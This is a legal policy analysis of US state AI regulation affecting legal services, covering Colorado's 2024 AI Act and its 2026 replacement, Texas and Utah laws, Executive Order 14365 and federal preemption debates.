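State legislatures have been much more willing than Congress to pass AI laws. In 2026 they introduced 1,539 AI-related bills and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Only some of these laws affect legal settings. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws it considers too burdensome, but Congress has not passed a statute that overrides them.

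### Colorado's AI Act of 2024

The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, was the most ambitious state law to reach legal services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) placed duties on businesses whose AI made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. Such a decision had to have a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident received something in one of eight listed categories, or on its cost or terms. One of these categories was "a legal service".

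Suppose a legal aid office can help only 300 of its 1,000 applicants and uses software to score each case's urgency. Under the act, the office would have had to tell applicants about the software before deciding. It would also have had to give anyone it turned away the main reasons, an explanation of the software's role, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The act would also have required a risk management program and yearly impact assessments, except for organizations with fewer than 50 employees that met several conditions, including not training the system on their own data. Many law firms could have qualified for this exemption.

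The act would have done little about fabricated citations, because a chatbot that invents cases for a lawyer's brief does not determine whether the client gets a lawyer or at what price. The act also generally exempted chatbots that only gave information or answered questions, if their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content. Their operators still had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

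An earlier draft of Colorado's bill would have covered more of the justice system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) put criminal case assessments, sentencing, plea agreements, parole and release at the top of the list. The later *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) omitted them but kept legal services. Even with the longer list, the duties would have fallen on people "doing business" in Colorado, a phrase that fits the seller of a risk assessment tool better than the court that uses it.

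### What Colorado took from federal documents

Parts of the act closely follow federal texts from 2022 and 2023, none of which had bound private companies.

| Colorado's act (2024) | Earlier federal text |
|---|---|
| "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" | "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" (Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022) |
| "actual or perceived"; "limited proficiency in the English language" | "actual or perceived"; "limited English proficiency" (Biden's order on racial equity, February 2023) |
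| "material legal or similarly significant effect" | "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" (Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2023 bill) |
| Risk programs judged partly by NIST's framework | AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, January 2023) |

The strongest evidence of borrowing is the definition of "algorithmic discrimination", a term that the Blueprint and Biden's equity order also used. The Blueprint's definition lacks the two phrases in the second row, so Colorado's drafters, or whoever wrote the text they copied, had probably seen the order. They also replaced "unjustified" with "unlawful", which tied the definition to existing discrimination law.

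The origin of "similarly significant effect" is less certain. Colorado's 2021 privacy law already used much the same phrase, which goes back to European data protection law. But unlike the failed Algorithmic Accountability Act, the privacy law did not list legal services.

NIST's framework, which was voluntary under federal law, had the greatest legal effect. Colorado's act required a business's risk program to be reasonable in light of that framework or an equivalent standard. A business that broke the act also had a defense if it discovered and fixed the violation through user feedback, red-teaming or an internal review, and otherwise complied with either NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework.

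Colorado's act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, so NIST could have changed the state's standard without a vote by the Colorado legislature. Companies in Colorado could then have relied on a revised text without the references to diversity that Trump's AI Action Plan recommended removing.

### How Colorado replaced the act before it began

According to the National Law Review, Polis signed the act with reservations and asked lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Lawmakers could not agree on a rewrite in 2025 and postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026.

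Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On April 27, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did not want to enforce the act that summer, because a replacement was coming.

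Polis signed the replacement in May, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described its support as broad and bipartisan. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits, but not legal services, which the 2024 law covered.

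Lawmakers also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the impact assessments and the credit for following NIST's framework. Existing discrimination law still applies, and a contract generally cannot make one company pay for another's share of the fault. The remaining duties are closer to the Blueprint's principles on notice and human alternatives. A business must give notice that it uses the software and explain the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person affected can ask to correct wrong data and have someone reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

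The new act defines human review more precisely than the old one. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". An official who merely approves each score would not meet this standard.

The legal aid applicants in the earlier example lose most of their protection unless a court treats publicly funded legal aid as an essential government service or a public benefit. A law firm that uses software to rank job applicants is still covered and must give the new explanations to those it rejects, but it owes no similar explanation to clients when the same kind of software sets their fees.

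Neither act lets an individual sue for a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the new one, usually after giving the business 60 days to fix the problem. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that Weiser's office published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind the office and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them.

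Mills reported in October that xAI's case was continuing, although it challenged Colorado's old act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) noted that the act was "never implemented". For more than two years Colorado was the leading example of a state that regulated AI in legal services, yet nobody received a notice or an appeal under the act.

### Texas, Utah and police surveillance

Texas's AI act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, took effect in January 2026. It bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. It also restricts how state and local governments identify people from biometric data or from images collected online without consent. But this restriction applies only if the practice would violate a right the person already has under other law, so it adds little protection for someone whom police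 misidentify.

Texas also borrowed from NIST. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Biden's 2023 order had commissioned that profile, and Texas's Republican legislature gave it legal weight several months after Trump revoked the order.

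Utah addressed legal chatbots more directly in 2025, when it amended its AI disclosure law to classify some conversations with generative AI as high-risk. These include conversations that provide personalized "legal advice or services" that a person could reasonably rely on for an important decision. Professionals must disclose the AI in such conversations. This duty covers occupations that the state's commerce department regulates, but the state supreme court licenses Utah lawyers. If a consumer clearly asks, a company that sells a legal chatbot must disclose that the consumer is dealing with AI, but Utah did not require the chatbot's advice to be correct.

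States differ in how they regulate police technology. Niparko describes a New Mexico law, in force since July 2026, that bars users of automated license plate readers from sharing the data if they reasonably believe it could assist immigration enforcement. Colorado lawmakers considered three bills in 2026 to limit law enforcement's access to potentially identifying data but postponed all three indefinitely, according to a summary by the General Assembly's staff.

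### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. He argued that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states force developers to build "ideological bias" into their models. The only state law he named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

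That quotation omits the word "unlawful," which comes just before it in Colorado's definition. The definition covered only unlawful differential treatment or impact, and the act required businesses to take reasonable care, not to reach equal results. Trump therefore described a broader ban than Colorado had passed, though the concern had some basis, because a cautious company might still have adjusted an accurate system to avoid a lawsuit.

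The order gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some to the task force.
- States with laws on that list were to lose access to certain leftover funds from a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
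- The Federal Communications Commission's chair had to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC's chair had to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

Two White House advisers also had to draft a bill to preempt, or displace, conflicting state laws. Trump told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data center infrastructure (with an exception for general permitting reforms), or on "State government procurement and use of AI". The last carve-out matters most in legal settings because it would protect a state's rules for its own police, prosecutors and courts. But the carve-outs limit only the proposed bill, so the order does not stop the task force from challenging a law in one of these areas, or an agency from withholding a grant because of it.

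The Justice Department created the litigation task force in January 2026. In November it formed another group, which coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A federal regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency that power. An executive order can do so only if the Constitution or a statute authorizes it. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized headlines that said Trump had blocked state AI laws when he had only told officials to look for ways to do so.

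The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum instructing state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners so that the United States would comply with an international court's ruling. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court agreed that the memorandum did not bind the state's courts. Although Bush had an important foreign policy reason, no law gave him the power to compel them.

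The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that some other federal law forbids the state's rule. Trump suggested arguing that states unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. A state law that favored local AI companies over outside ones would be much easier to challenge.

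The FTC's statement would also have limited force, because it would be guidance and under *Loper Bright* judges decide for themselves what the FTC Act means. The theory about "truthful outputs" would not fit Colorado's new act well, because a company can comply by disclosing its software's role and offering human review, without changing any output.

The funding conditions could work without a court victory, because a state that needs the money may agree not to enforce its law while a grant lasts. The order invites agencies to ask for such agreements. However, as in the sanctuary cities case, agencies would need to show that the statute authorizing each grant allows the condition.

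### Congress and the moratorium

Congress can preempt state AI laws, and it came close in 2025. In May, the House voted 215–214 to pass a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state and local AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on July 1. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense act also failed, and Trump signed his order soon afterward.

The House vote is weak evidence of support for the ban because the ban was one part of a huge tax and spending bill. The Senate voted on the ban alone, but that vote is also an imperfect measure because some senators who wanted preemption joined the majority once the ban had clearly lost.

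In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a shorter override. Their draft would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

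Congress had made little progress by the fall. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that House Democrats had asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so a preemption bill will need their support. As of early December 2026, states could still enforce their AI laws unless a court had blocked them.

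### Preemption and three state rules

How far a federal override could reach in legal settings depends on whom the state rule governs.

Colorado's new act is a consumer statute and the easiest of the three kinds of rule to preempt. It governs businesses, many of which sell across state lines, so Congress could override it under its power over interstate commerce. Until Congress acts, the task force has a weaker case. It could argue that the required explanations violate companies' free speech rights, but courts often let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. The leading Supreme Court case, from 1985, concerned a lawyer's advertisement.

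A state supreme court's conduct rule for lawyers is harder for the task force to challenge. The general duty of competence applies whether a lawyer uses a chatbot or a library, so it is hard to describe as an AI law. The task force could apply that label to a separate rule requiring lawyers to tell clients about AI, since the order does not define "State AI laws", but it would still have to find a federal law that the rule violates.

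Congress can displace state control of lawyers when it legislates clearly. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a nonlawyer patent agent from preparing patent applications, because a federal statute let the Patent Office authorize such agents. Vague wording is less likely to work. In 2005, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the FTC's attempt to apply a financial privacy statute to practicing lawyers. The court would not assume, without a clear statement in the law, that Congress meant to regulate a profession traditionally left to the states. A law that preempted "state AI laws" but did not mention lawyers would be open to the same objection.

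A court's own AI policy is the best protected from federal override. California requires its courts to control how their staff use generative AI. Because the state is governing its own employees, the order's carve-out for government use would probably cover such a policy. Even if Congress left out the carve-out, dictating how state courts manage their clerks would raise constitutional objections like those in *Printz*, the case about state officers. Congress could still offer courts money on the condition that they change their policies.

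### The arguments over one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that companies cannot easily vary some products by state. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if one large state requires an expensive change, customers in other states may pay for it even though they did not elect that state's lawmakers. Small companies also have fewer lawyers to track new rules. Colorado gave businesses three start dates and then a different set of duties, which must have wasted some of the money they spent preparing.

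This argument is weaker for legal services. A company that sells an app for tenants facing eviction already has to adapt it to each state, because notice periods, defenses and court forms differ. One more required disclosure adds to that work, but the patchwork already exists. Lawyers have long had to follow the conduct rules of each state where they practice.

Supporters of state authority also point out that states can correct their mistakes. Colorado's lawmakers narrowed their act after businesses objected, and other states learned from its difficulties. Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state lawmakers had moved from sweeping bills to more targeted ones by June 2026. This shift weakens the case for an urgent federal override, although the threat of an override may have encouraged lawmakers to make it.

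In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a framework is compatible with state authority over legal settings, because Congress could set national rules for how companies build and test powerful models and leave states to decide what a lawyer owes a client or when police may rely on an AI match.

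The 2025 moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones. A national rule would be an improvement for people turned away from legal help by software only if it gave them protections comparable to the notice and appeal that Colorado once promised.
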